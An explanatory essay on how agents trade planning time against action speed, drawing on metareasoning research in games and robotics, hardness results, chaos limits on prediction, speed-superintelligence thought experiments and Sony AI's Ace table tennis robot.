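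The gate tended to plan longer in dangerous positions in Tetris and Snake, but less in Pac-Man. In Tetris, it planned for one frame when the board was nearly empty and for two or four when the pieces were piled high, since a badly placed piece does more damage then. In Snake, it mostly reacted at once, but was more likely to plan for three frames when the snake was running out of room. In Pac-Man, it picked k = 1 when a ghost was close and k = 4 when the nearest ghost was far away. A careful plan is worth more when a ghost is near, but the ghost may catch Pac-Man before the plan is ready.

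The gate's choices also depended on the time left. With 300 ticks left, it mostly chose the smallest search in both board games, and with 4,100 it used the larger ones much more. Muppidi and colleagues also tried a stricter version of Hex in which a player who runs out of time loses immediately. In this version, the gate averaged at least 0.69 against every fixed budget, largely because it conserved time while opponents that searched more ran out.

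### Running it on real hardware

During training, the software simulated the search's delay by moving the game forward by the right number of frames. To check that this was realistic, Muppidi and colleagues ran the game on one graphics processor (GPU) and the search on another, without retraining. They tried three games, three models of GPU and five speeds from 8 to 12 frames per second.

In Tetris, only 0.014 per cent of searches were late on the fastest GPU at any speed. On the slowest, 0.05 per cent were late at 8 frames per second and 51 per cent at 12. A system that looks reliable can thus be close to a speed at which half its plans come too late. Pac-Man was harder to keep up with, and 3.9 per cent of searches were late even on the fastest GPU at 12 frames per second.

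Scores changed much less than these figures suggest, and at nine frames per second they stayed close to the simulation scores. One likely reason is that the fast policy kept playing while a late search finished. The conveyor belt in the previous section had no such reactive layer, so every late decision let a part through.

### The regress of planning about planning

The ghosts keep moving while the program computes k, so it has the same regress problem as Lin's agent, which had to decide how much time to spend deciding.

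Conitzer and Sandholm proved in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that three simple versions of metareasoning, or reasoning about what to compute, are NP-hard. A fast method that solved every case of an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists think none exists.

One version of the trade-off involves dividing computing time between several problems. In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, a newspaper company gets its orders at midnight and needs delivery routes for three cities by 5 a.m. It already has usable routes, but computing can improve them. In five hours, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all of them on the third city, so one extra hour changes the whole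 schedule. The problem is NP-hard even if the company knows exactly how much each hour of computing will save. It becomes easy if each additional hour on a city helps less than the one before, but many algorithms have a start-up phase in which nothing improves.

In another version, the agent must choose which of its options to examine. A robot can dig for gold, silver or copper, each at a different site, or not dig at all, but it has time to run only some of the tests for these metals. With five units of time, it should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should use the remaining time to test for gold, which would be better still. Otherwise it should test for copper. Finding the best first test is NP-hard even when each site allows only one simple test.

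In the hardest version, the agent must work out what situation it is in. A robot comes to a gap in the floor that may be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. It can climb down a staircase or jump over a hole, but if it guesses wrong it is destroyed, so it should walk away unless it is certain. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, because if it is, the gap must be a staircase. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping a small object and listening for it to land. The right first test therefore depends on how many tests the robot has time for. This problem is PSPACE-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as NP-hard problems and probably harder.

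### Is a cheap gate good enough?

Conitzer and Sandholm called for approximate methods of metareasoning that are always fast, and did not intend their results as an argument against it. Their theorems are about finding the best allocation in every possible case, but an agent can settle for a good allocation in most of the cases it meets.

The gate is such a method. Running it once takes far less time than a search, and Muppidi and colleagues give this as their answer to the regress. Most of the computation behind the decision happened during training, much as Russell and Subramanian's designer looks for a bounded-optimal program in advance. The gate also simplifies the problem by choosing from only four options and not reconsidering until the chosen time is up. This saves computation, but a program that has just started a four-frame search cannot cut it short when a ghost turns round.

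The five games show that a gate requiring little compute can beat a fixed budget. Muppidi and colleagues had no optimal allocation to compare it with, so their results don't show how close the gate comes to one. A gate is also limited by the planner it controls. In Tetris, with the same delay of four frames, planners trained in different ways scored from 3.6 to 69.0, a much larger difference than the gate made.

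*Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire*, by Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, studies plans that expire and includes a comparison with the optimum. In one example, an agent wants to get to the airport by bus or taxi. It should work out the details of the bus plan only if it can finish before the bus leaves. Suppose instead that the agent has two unfinished plans, each needing five more minutes of computing, and both expire in six minutes. If it divides the time equally, it will finish neither, so it has to give up on one to have any chance of finishing the other.

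Allocating the time perfectly is NP-hard here too, even when the agent knows every deadline, although it becomes manageable under a suitable form of diminishing returns. Shperberg and colleagues propose a greedy rule that works on the plan with the highest value of

−ln(1 − f)/e

where e is the most productive amount of time to spend on the plan and f is the chance that the agent will have a valid plan by then. A plan with a 50 per cent chance after two minutes gets a value of 0.35 per minute. One with an 80 per cent chance after six minutes gets 0.27, so the agent should start with the quicker plan.

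In tests with 2 to 100 candidate plans, the greedy rule produced a plan in time in 77 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 52 per cent for always working on the plan most likely to succeed and 36 per cent for giving every plan equal turns. Shperberg and colleagues could compute the best possible policy only for six test settings with two plans each, where the greedy rule's success rate was 3 to 7 percentage points below the optimum. Computing the optimum took up to 147 seconds, while the greedy rule took at most 0.33 seconds.

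In *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning*, Sung, Shperberg and colleagues (2024) found a similar result for robots that have to plan and carry out a task before a deadline. Allocating planning effort is again NP-hard, but an approximation that needs little computation did almost as well as a tree search over possible allocations.

There is decent evidence that the regress doesn't stop an agent from acting in practice, as long as the agent has met similar problems before or knows roughly how long its plans will take. But all these tests measure average success, and a rule that is nearly optimal on average may still give too little time to the one decision that destroys the robot at the edge of the gap.

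### Robots that decide when to think

Lin's rule from the first section estimates the benefit of more planning from the latest improvement. This is often hard to do for robot motion planners. In *Learning When to Quit*, Sung, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2021) give the example of an L-shaped robot that must get past a wall with a wide opening far away and a narrow one nearby. The planner usually finds the long route through the wide opening first, makes little progress for a while, then suddenly finds the short route through the narrow one. In 20 runs with the same start and goal, this sudden improvement came at different times, and in some runs the planner might not find the short route at all. They therefore trained a stopping rule on records of earlier planning runs, and they report that it worked well in simulation.

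A robot can also choose between different planners. In *DIRECT*, Dao, Ganai and colleagues (2026) studied robots in which a vision-language model, a neural network that processes images and text, breaks an instruction such as tidying a bookshelf into steps. A separate learned policy then carries out the movements. Some of these models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. On a simulated benchmark, one model scored 48 out of 100 on average with reasoning and 32 without it, but reasoning increased the time per plan from 1.9 to 121 seconds. On 44 per cent of the tasks, the model did at least as well without reasoning.

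The robot could therefore skip reasoning on many tasks if it could tell in advance which ones didn't need it. Dao and colleagues trained a small router to predict this from an image of the scene and the instruction. The router takes 20 to 50 milliseconds, while even the fastest planner takes more than a second, so deciding how to plan again adds little time. With the model above, the router came within a point of the full reasoning score and cut the average time by about a third, to 82 seconds.

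It saved more on a real robot arm that had to bag groceries from heaviest to lightest. The router chose a planner for each step.

| Planner | Success | Average planning time |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 48% | 2.2 s |
| With reasoning | 90% | 19.6 s |
| Router | 95% | 6.9 s |

Stronger models gained less from reasoning on the simulated benchmark. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 61 with minimal reasoning and 64 with more. Gemini-ER 1.6, a Google model for robotics, scored 63 at both settings, although the longer reasoning tripled its planning time. This might mean capable planners face a milder trade-off, or only that the remaining failures on this benchmark have causes other than too little reasoning.

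These results reproduce only part of what the games showed. Dao and colleagues penalize latency, but groceries and books stay where they are while the arm waits, so a slow plan works as well as a fast one once it arrives. An average of 6.9 seconds is fast enough for packing a bag but too slow for catching something that falls off the table.

### Mice, planning programs and a robot predator

In *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning*, Espinosa, Wink and colleagues (2022) restored time pressure by having a robot chase mice. The mice had to cross a six-sided arena, 2.34 metres across and full of obstacles, to reach a reward. The robot searched for them and blew a puff of air at any mouse that came within 27.5 centimetres of it. Two mice made 230 runs and avoided the puff in 86 per cent of them.

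Espinosa and colleagues then replaced the mice with planning programs that had to escape from the same robot while moving at the mice's average speed, 0.76 metres per second. The arena's cells are 11 centimetres apart, so a program had about 150 milliseconds to plan each move. To leave room for other delays, it could use only three quarters of that time, which was enough to examine about 1,000 branches of the search tree.

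In a simulation that paused for each move, a standard tree search for partly hidden situations had to examine 175,000 branches per move to survive as often as the mice. At the speed of the real system, that would take about 20 seconds, long enough for a mouse to run 15 metres. Espinosa and colleagues therefore wrote a planner that uses the layout of the arena to ignore most of the tree. It finds places where sheltered areas open into exposed ones, because the choice of route matters most there, and considers only the shortest paths between them. This planner matched the mice with about 100 branches.

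In the real arena, each program played 100 episodes with about 1,000 branches per move. Only the new planner survived about as often as the mice. It had ten times the computing it had needed in the simulation, so planning time was no longer the main limit at this speed and in this arena. In principle, a processor about 175 times as fast could have brought the standard search to the same level, but the new planner reached it on the existing hardware by choosing better what to compute.

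The planner also started every episode with a map of the obstacles and a model of the predator's behavior, which a robot in a city would not have. The predator was a robot that followed a simple routine. It drove to where it had last seen its prey or else checked a random hidden cell. A planner that knows this much about its opponent can safely ignore most possible futures.

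## Whether thinking a million times faster removes the trade-off

In the mouse experiment, a processor 175 times as fast would in principle have let the standard search match the mice. A much larger speed-up raises the question of whether planning time would still be short. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) on "speed superintelligence", his term for a mind that does what a human mind does, only much faster. His simplest example is a simulated human brain on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

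Suppose an agent has human judgement or better and thinks a million times as fast as a person, so that in one second it can do as much thinking as a person does in 11.6 days. Nobody has built such an agent, but it is a useful limiting case for asking whether faster thinking removes the need to choose between acting quickly and acting well.

### A world that barely moves

Bostrom imagines a mind that runs at 10,000 times human speed and whose friend drops a teacup. To the mind, the cup takes several hours to fall to the carpet, which is enough time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap.

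The same picture suggests that the trade-off would vanish. The fast mind can check a plan for a day of its own time in 86 milliseconds, while a pedestrian walks about 12 centimetres. If the check takes only a few seconds of its own time, the pedestrian moves less than the width of a hair. In the toy model of the first section, a computer a million times as fast would stop planning after 32 microseconds, when its plan is within one ten-millionth of perfect.

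Thinking a million times faster than a human may be physically possible. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, an essay on very fast minds, estimates that brain-like electronic circuits could compute a thought in about a thousand clock cycles or fewer. At billions of cycles per second, such a mind would experience a subjective year every thirty seconds. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, estimates that computers still switch about 100,000 times more slowly than the physical limit for ordinary matter.

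The argument seems sound for decisions that a sensible person gets right after a few days of thinking. But the toy model assumes that planning removes errors at a steady rate, so that a plan is nearly perfect after a few multiples of T. Progress is far slower on many planning problems.

### Six more steps of lookahead

Suppose an agent has ten options at each step and examines every possible sequence of actions. There are 10 sequences of one step, 100 of two steps and 10ⁿ of n steps. Each further step takes ten times as much computing, and a million is ten multiplied by itself six times. A million-fold speed-up therefore lets the agent look six steps further ahead in the same time. More generally, the number of extra steps is

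ln S / ln b

where S is the speed-up and b the number of options per step.

Xu and colleagues' simulated city agent has 16 options at each step, so by the formula, a millionfold speedup lets it plan five steps further ahead. A program a million times as fast as the one in the first section would check all five-step sequences in about a millisecond. It would need 18 minutes to check all ten-step sequences, which cover only five seconds if each action lasts half a second.

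Sandberg cites Stuart Russell's point that calculative rationality, which means eventually finding the right action, would become perfect rationality on an infinitely fast machine. A machine that is only a million times faster is still very far from that on problems that grow like this one.

An agent with good judgement wouldn't search this way. If it can discard all but two options at each step, the same speed-up lets it look 20 steps further instead of six. Better judgement can also replace speed. In the mouse arena, the planner that Espinosa and colleagues wrote performed as well as the standard search would if it ran 1,750 times faster.

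### What the hardness results prove

Several theorems suggest that no algorithm, however clever, can avoid the explosion every time. John Reif proved in 1979 that planning the movements of an object with many joints among obstacles is PSPACE-hard. The difficulty comes from the number of joints. When that number is fixed, there are exact methods whose running time grows only as a power of the complexity of the surroundings, although the power is higher for robots with more joints.

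Tom Bylander proved a similar result in 1994 for symbolic planning, in which a program describes the world as a list of facts that are true or false. Each action requires certain facts and changes others. Just deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-hard, even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. A list of 50 facts allows about a million billion situations. If a planner's running time doubles with every added fact, running it a million times faster lets it handle about 20 more facts in the same time.

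An easy planning problem can have a very long solution. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. A simple rule gives every move, so a planner hardly has to think. But 64 discs take at least 18 billion billion moves, and thinking faster doesn't reduce the time needed to physically move each disc.

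When actions have random outcomes, a planner can use a simulator to sample what might happen. Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng analysed this approach in a 2002 paper. Their algorithm tries each of k actions C times in the simulator, then does the same from every resulting state, down to a depth of H steps. It needs roughly (kC)ᴴ simulated steps, however many states the world has, which helps an agent in a complicated environment. But with ten actions and ten samples of each, every further step takes 100 times as much computing, so a million-fold speed-up lets the agent plan only three steps further ahead.

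They also proved that no planner with access only to such a simulator can avoid exponential growth in every case. The hard cases resemble a combination lock that opens only when every digit is right. With H binary digits there are 2ᴴ combinations, and each failed attempt rules out only the combination tried.

All these results are about the worst case. A problem can be PSPACE-hard even if most of the cases an agent meets are easy. Sandberg's example is 3-SAT, the problem of finding true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. It is a standard NP-hard problem, yet engineers routinely solve large cases of it when they design circuits.

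The theorems by Reif and Bylander also concern exact answers, and an agent can often accept a plan that is good but not optimal. Kearns, Mansour and Ng showed that near-optimal plans can be hard to find too, but their result assumes a planner that can only run a simulator of the environment, without inspecting how it works. An agent that understands its environment may not need to find a plan by guessing.

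An agent can also change the task. A robot that cannot find a way to carry a table through a crowded room can ask someone to move the chairs. The theorems therefore show that speed does not guarantee a perfect plan for every problem, but they give little reason to think that a fast mind would often run out of time in a kitchen or on a street.

### Predicting colliding balls

Even unlimited computing doesn't help with problems that are hard because the agent lacks information. In a chaotic system, for example, small initial differences grow exponentially. Suppose balls collide on a table and each collision multiplies the error in their predicted positions by ten. If the agent knows the positions to within a micrometre, its prediction is off by a centimetre after four collisions. To predict six more collisions with the same accuracy, it would have to know the positions a million times more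 precisely, to within a hundredth of the width of an atom.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated the growth for a simplified pinball machine. A ball bounces without friction between three round discs of radius R, at least a distance L apart. Suppose the agent's estimate of the ball's path is off sideways by a small amount db. Because the disc is round, the ball hits a point where the surface has a slightly different angle, and the difference dθ is at least db/R. Reflection doubles it, so the predicted and actual paths now diverge by an angle of 2dθ. By the time the ball reaches the next disc, the error is at least

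2L dθ ≥ (2L/R) db

With R = 2 centimetres and L = 5 centimetres, the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An initial error the size of an atom reaches 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, which is more than a disc's radius, so the agent can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disc. Heninger also points out that quantum mechanics rules out a much smaller initial error, because measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

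A good camera might locate the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre. The error would then exceed the radius of a disc on the fourth bounce. Measuring a million times more precisely would delay this until the twelfth bounce.

Faster thinking lets the agent work through the geometry sooner, but it doesn't provide that precision because the measurement is the same. The agent could average many readings, but if their errors are independent, a million-fold gain in precision requires a trillion readings. A camera that takes a thousand pictures per second would need about 32 years to collect them, and the ball would have to stay still the whole time.

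Larger systems have similar limits. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from AI Impacts, which also published Heninger's post, puts the limit for detailed weather forecasts at about ten days. Raye notes in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* that each additional day requires exponentially finer data. AI Impacts also argues that chaos in the brain would make even a near-perfect copy of someone's brain diverge from the original within about a second. If so, simulating every neuron in a pedestrian's brain wouldn't let a robot predict whether they will step off the kerb five seconds from now. This argument is more speculative than the pinball calculation, and much of what people do, such as stopping at a red light, is predictable without such a simulation.

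### Correcting instead of predicting

A limit on prediction doesn't necessarily limit skill. Heninger notes that professional pinball players rarely let the ball bounce around among the discs. Instead, they catch it with the flippers and aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. They can keep playing for much longer than 12 bounces because they avoid the part of the table where they would have to predict the bounces. AI Impacts adds that a machine could beat human players by reacting faster.

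*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects more broadly that if chaos prevented effective planning, it would prevent humans from planning too, and they clearly manage. Anyone who thinks chaos leaves a smarter agent little room for improvement has to show that people have already found most of the regularities in the world, and there is no obvious reason to believe that. This objection doesn't dispute Heninger's calculation, only the conclusion drawn from it. The post is about whether a superintelligent AI could outwit humanity, but the objection also applies to a robot in a room.

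The strongest reply is that an agent that keeps observing and correcting often doesn't need to predict far ahead. Suppose the agent can nudge the pinball between bounces. After each bounce it measures how far the ball is off course, to within a tenth of a millimetre, and corrects by that amount. The remaining error is at most a tenth of a millimetre and grows to about half a millimetre by the next bounce, when the agent corrects it again. If the nudges are accurate, the error stays at about that size however many times the ball bounces, even though the agent never predicts more than one bounce at a time.

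Speed is very useful for this kind of control. Take a weight balanced on top of a light rod of length l. A small tilt grows roughly in proportion to

exp(t √(g/l))

where t is time and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the rod is a metre long, the tilt nearly doubles in 0.2 seconds, about the time a person needs to react, and many people can learn to balance it. If the rod is a centimetre long, the tilt would grow more than 500-fold in that time, so the weight falls before anyone can respond. A controller that responds within a millisecond has to deal with a growth of only 3 per cent. It can use a crude prediction and a small push, because it corrects the error while the error is still small.

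Sometimes a controller needs no observations. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, two rods joined end to end that normally swing chaotically. Shaking it at a high frequency forces it into a predictable upright position. The weather is harder to control. AI Impacts considers it partly controllable, for instance by seeding clouds, but anyone who tried would have to adjust their interventions daily as new errors grew.

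Correcting an action through feedback requires a new measurement, an actuator that can respond in time and another chance to act. A billiards player can't correct a shot once the ball has left the cue, and errors in the ball's path grow with every collision. Similarly, a robot jumping across a gap can correct its run-up until its feet leave the ground, but after that it may be unable to compensate for a mistake. For such actions, the agent has to predict the whole movement in advance or choose one that tolerates larger errors.

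### Bodies, sensors and signals

In Bostrom's example, a mind running at 10,000 times human speed has time to order a new teacup while the old one falls, but it doesn't catch the old one. A cup takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre. That would feel like 75 minutes to Bostrom's mind, less than the several hours he describes, and like five days to a mind a million times faster than a human's. Suppose the mind controls a robot hand that can speed up and slow down at 20 metres per second squared. If the hand starts moving as soon as the cup falls, it can travel at most 1.02 metres and stop before the cup lands. If it starts after a human reaction time of 0.2 seconds, it can travel at most 0.32 metres.

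Instant thinking therefore roughly triples the hand's reach. But even with five days of thought, this hand can't catch a cup that falls a metre and a half away. The vehicle in the first section would also still need its 10 metres to brake. In both examples, the agent loses nothing by thinking carefully, so planning no longer involves a trade-off. But moving faster may still make the hand less accurate, for the reasons behind Fitts's law.

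A fast mind might use a faster body. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, mentions that such a mind could partly cope with the slow outside world by being very small or by living in a virtual one. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that smaller machines generally work faster, and gives the example of kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells and takes up to 200 steps per second. Even at that rate, each step would seem to last 83 minutes to a mind a million times as fast as a human one. Each step is also only about 8 nanometres long, so the protein covers less than two thousandths of a millimetre per second. Being fast for its size doesn't help a small machine much if the task is to catch a cup or stop a car.

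Sandberg notes that the world looks dim and noisy to a fast sensor, because less light or sound arrives during each reading. Suppose a camera takes 100 pictures per second and collects 10,000 particles of light per pixel in each. If it took pictures a million times as fast, it would collect one particle per pixel in every hundred pictures on average, so nearly every pixel in each picture would be black. To match the original image quality, the fast mind would have to combine a million pictures, which would take as long as one original picture.

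A mind that thinks a million times faster may still have to choose between acting now on a rough estimate and waiting for a better one. If the errors in a camera's pictures are independent, averaging 16 pictures reduces the error to a quarter, which takes 0.27 seconds at 60 pictures per second. The fast mind can do three days' worth of human thinking in that time, but its speed doesn't change how far a ball or a car moves while it waits. Sandberg warns that fast decisions aren't always better, since they may rest on little data.

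Signals also take time to travel. In an optical fibre, they move at about 70 per cent of the speed of light. If the robot's mind runs in a data centre 100 kilometres away, a question and its answer take about a millisecond, which the mind experiences as about 16 minutes. A round trip to the other side of the Earth takes about 0.19 seconds, or more than two days of the mind's time. Putting the mind inside the robot would avoid this delay, but if the agent has to coordinate many distant bodies, each of them will have to make some decisions alone.

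### When the trade-off disappears, shrinks or returns

The trade-off can disappear for a task of fixed difficulty. Sandberg's example is car navigation. People take minutes to plan a trip, and by the 1990s computers were fast enough to do it for them. Getting a route sooner is more convenient, but if the computer finds a good one before the driver wants to leave, there is little reason to accept a worse one to save time. The fast mind would be in the same position whenever further thought stops improving its plan before the world has changed enough to matter.

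A task with a fixed deadline may still benefit from more computing after the machine is fast enough to meet the deadline. An airbag's control unit has to decide within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash whether to inflate the bag. According to Sandberg, dedicated electronics could do this in the early 1970s, and later gains in speed mostly went into more sophisticated decisions, although better sensors may have contributed more. In such cases the trade-off shrinks, and the remaining errors come increasingly from the evidence and the movement, which faster thinking does little to improve.

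The trade-off returns when the agent's opponents become equally fast. As Sandberg points out, nothing would change if everything sped up equally. Being slightly faster than everyone else in financial markets can bring large profits, so firms have an incentive to keep speeding up until the cost outweighs the gain. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* describes trading machines that decide so quickly that they can't usefully communicate with similarly fast machines more than a few kilometres away, because conditions change before the message arrives. A trader that spends an extra millisecond checking its plan may miss the opportunity.

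Markets are an extreme case because an order is just a message and takes hardly any time to carry out. If two robot hands race for the same falling cup, each needs up to 450 milliseconds to move, so a planner that takes a millisecond longer loses very little unless the hands are otherwise evenly matched. In physical contests between fast minds, bodies and sensors would often limit the speed, so both sides would usually have time to think carefully between moves.

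Even without an opponent, an agent or its owner can bring the trade-off back by taking on harder tasks. A robot that plans easily for one room may have to coordinate a warehouse, or its owner may want it to plan twenty steps ahead instead of ten. With ten options per step and no good way to discard any, the longer plan takes ten billion times as much computing, so a million-fold speed-up falls short by a factor of 10,000. The owner can also use up the gain by making the robot move faster, as in the toy model. Whether a very fast agent has time to spare therefore depends partly on how much of its speed is kept as a safety margin and how much is used for more ambitious work.

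## A table tennis robot that does its planning before the match

An agent can decide faster if it has done most of the computing beforehand. Ace, a table tennis robot that Sony AI described in *Nature* in April 2026, shows how far this can go. Table tennis leaves almost no time for planning. Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* that the ball can travel at more than 20 metres per second and spin at 1,000 radians per second (about 160 turns per second). It often takes less than a quarter of a second to fly from one player to the other.

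### How Ace sees, decides and moves

According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), nine ordinary cameras locate the ball 200 times per second, to within millimetres. Ace also has to measure the spin, which bends the ball's flight and changes how it bounces. Three more camera units measure the spin up to 700 times per second (Sony AI, 2026). Movable mirrors and a telephoto lens keep each unit pointed at the ball, and its event sensor registers only changes in brightness instead of taking whole pictures.

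The measurements go to a policy, a neural network that controls the arm. It learned entirely in simulation, by reinforcement learning, and Sony AI then used it on the real robot without further training. A second network, the critic, guided the training by estimating how well each situation would turn out. The critic received the exact state of the simulated ball, while the policy received only imperfect readings like those from real cameras. With this guidance, the policy learned to combine its readings and anticipate the ball's path.

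The critic is used only in training. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) describes the 2026 version of Ace, in which the policy has about 4.5 million weights and the critic about 51.5 million, so 92 per cent of the weights are not used in a match. If the policy uses each of its weights once per decision, it needs about 9 million arithmetic operations, which would take about a millisecond on a processor that performs 10 billion per second. Sony AI had made the critic eight times as large as before, which improved training without increasing decision latency.

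The arm has eight joints, receives a new target position every millisecond and follows it with a delay of less than 6 milliseconds. At the racket's top speed of 22 metres per second, that delay puts the racket up to 12.8 centimetres behind its target, which is enough to miss the ball. Mukai and colleagues measured how each joint responds and built the delays into the simulation, so the policy learned to control an arm with the same lag. They estimate that the simulated racket is on average 0.06 centimetres from where the real one would be. A known, constant delay does little harm to accuracy because training can compensate for it.

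### Where the 20 milliseconds go

Sony AI reports that Ace takes 20.2 milliseconds to go from perception to action, compared with roughly 230 milliseconds for elite players.

| Part | Time |
|---|---|
| Locating the ball | about 10 ms |
| Delay between the arm's commands and its movement | less than 6 ms |
| Everything else, including the policy's computation | at least 4 ms |
| Total | 20.2 ms |

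The last part is the total minus the other two, assuming the total includes the arm's delay. Either way, about half of the latency comes from seeing the ball. The policy's computation takes only a small part of the ball's time in the air.

A ball at 20 metres per second travels 40 centimetres in Ace's 20.2-millisecond reaction time and 4.6 metres in a human's 230 milliseconds, which is more than the 2.74-metre length of the table. If the ball takes 250 milliseconds to arrive, Ace has about 230 left for its stroke, and a person who waited to see the ball would have 20. Human players therefore have to judge from the opponent's movements where the ball will go, which recovers part of the time they lose through slow reactions. Because of this, the elevenfold difference in latency overstates Ace's advantage.

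Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist who lost to Ace, said the robot uses its extra time to move into position quickly and stop before it hits. She found it hard to predict where a ball from a stationary opponent would go. She said most strong players also look less busy than weaker ones.

### Results against elite and professional players

A table tennis match consists of several games, and a player wins a game by reaching 11 points. In April 2025, Ace played one match against each of five elite players and two professionals from the Japanese league. The elite players had more than ten years of experience and trained 20 hours a week on average. Licensed umpires refereed the matches. Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026) reports that Ace won three of its five matches against the elite players and lost both matches against the professionals, although it won one game against them.

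Journalists reported that the robot won one of seven against the professionals, but disagreed on whether these were games or matches. They must have been games, because there were only two matches, and a 3–1 defeat and a 3–0 defeat would add up to seven games. Sony AI later wrote that the robot won its "first game" against a professional in December 2025, apparently meaning its first match.

| Date | Opponents | Result |
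|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 5 elite players | Won 3 of 5 matches |
| April 2025 | 2 professionals | Lost both matches, won 1 game |
| December 2025 | 2 elite players | Beat both |
| December 2025 | 2 professionals | Beat one, lost to the other |
| March 2026 | 3 professionals | Beat each of them at least once |

The March matches were part of a longer series. Sony AI lists nine sessions between February and April 2026 against eight professionals, seven of whom lost at least one match to Ace. Mukai and colleagues count nine professionals, eight of whom lost to Ace. Five of the sessions on Sony AI's list were internal tests without outside umpires. In the other four, Ace won all its matches against Hirano and Miyuu Kihara, half of those against Fumiya Igarashi and a third of those against Tonin Ryuzaki.

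All eight professionals were facing Ace for the first time, so they had little chance to learn its weaknesses. One of them, Maki Shiomi, came back three weeks later and lost every match, after winning a quarter in the first session. That is only one player, and Sony AI may have improved the robot between the sessions.

Ace needed more than quick reactions to play at a professional level. It already reacted about eleven times as fast as its opponents when it lost to both professionals in 2025. Over the following year, Sony AI cut the time for locating the ball by only 1.5 milliseconds, to 8.5. It also gave the arm stronger motors, corrected the physics in the simulator, enlarged the networks and trained the policy on shots from earlier matches. Because it made these changes together, the results don't show how much each one helped.

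Ace lost mostly to men. Between February and April 2026, it won at least three quarters of its matches in every session against the four women it faced, while its results against the four men ranged from all wins to no wins. Hirano thought a man with a better serve or more power could break through its defence. Spin is another weakness. Ace now hits about as fast as professionals, but it can't produce their most extreme spin. In the 2025 matches, it returned more than 75 per cent of balls with up to 450 radians per second of spin, which is less than half the maximum a ball can reach.

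### From a stored serve to a learned response

Ace uses two forms of advance planning. The serve is the simpler one, because the robot decides when it starts. Torrente, Maeda and colleagues compute the complete movement in simulation (*Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm*, 2026), and the arm then repeats it without camera corrections. In official matches, up to 21 per cent of these serves won the point directly.

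A stored movement fails if the real situation differs too much from the planned one. Ace tosses the ball from a small cup, and the toss varies slightly. For the 2025 matches, Sony AI searched for good serves using a single simulated toss, but many failed on the real robot and had to be discarded. Later it simulated a range of tosses and kept only the serves that worked for all of them, and far fewer failed on the real robot.

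In a rally, the robot needs a response to any ball the opponent might play. Its policy converts the latest measurements into a movement and repeats the calculation as new measurements arrive. The policy more or less looks up a response instead of searching for one during the match, because the robot has already tried out strokes in simulation, where training strengthened those that led to good results.

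### Can an agent store a response to everything?

Researchers argued in the 1980s about how far this approach could go. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed that a program should work out a "universal plan" in advance, specifying how a robot should react to every situation it might meet on the way to a goal. A conventional plan is a fixed sequence of actions, which can fail when something unexpected happens. A robot with a universal plan only has to check its situation and take the corresponding action.

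Ginsberg objected in *Universal Planning* (1989) that such a plan would usually be far too large. Suppose a robot has n yes-or-no sensors and every combination of readings can occur. A complete table then needs 2ⁿ entries, so three sensors give 8 situations. If the robot only decides whether to act in each situation, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible universal plans.

A plan doesn't have to be a table, since an electronic circuit could compute the right action from the readings. Ginsberg therefore counted circuits too. Each of the g gates in a circuit has two inputs and one output. It can be one of 16 types, and each of its inputs can come from any of the n sensors or g gates. For a single yes-or-no action, there are at most

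16ᵍ (g + n)²ᵍ⁺¹

circuits with g gates. For every plan to have its own circuit, this number has to be at least as large as the number of plans, which is 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. Solving for g gives the size that most plans need.

| Sensors | Situations | Gates needed for most plans |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | at least 63 |
| 20 | about 1 million | at least 31,000 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | at least 20 million |

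Each additional sensor nearly doubles the size of the circuit. Allowing slightly wrong movements doesn't help, because the table is already based on a robot that decides only whether to act.

Ginsberg's count is correct, but it applies to a plan picked at random from all possible plans. Chapman (1989) replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that the same argument would prove vision impossible, since an image has far more pixels than any of these robots has sensors. Real tasks have structure that a program can exploit. Many combinations of sensor readings never occur, and many others call for the same action.

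Chapman demonstrated this on a problem from Ginsberg's article, in which a robot has to stack nine labelled blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks can be arranged in more than 362,880 ways. Chapman's program, Blockhead, copied stacks in a world with 45 blocks and about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, using a control circuit of only 152 gates. Blockhead uses movable markers to keep track of a few places in the scene. To reach a block under a pile, it moves the pile to the table one block at a time, without needing to identify the blocks in it. Nearly all the differences between the 10⁵⁶ arrangements are irrelevant to its next action.

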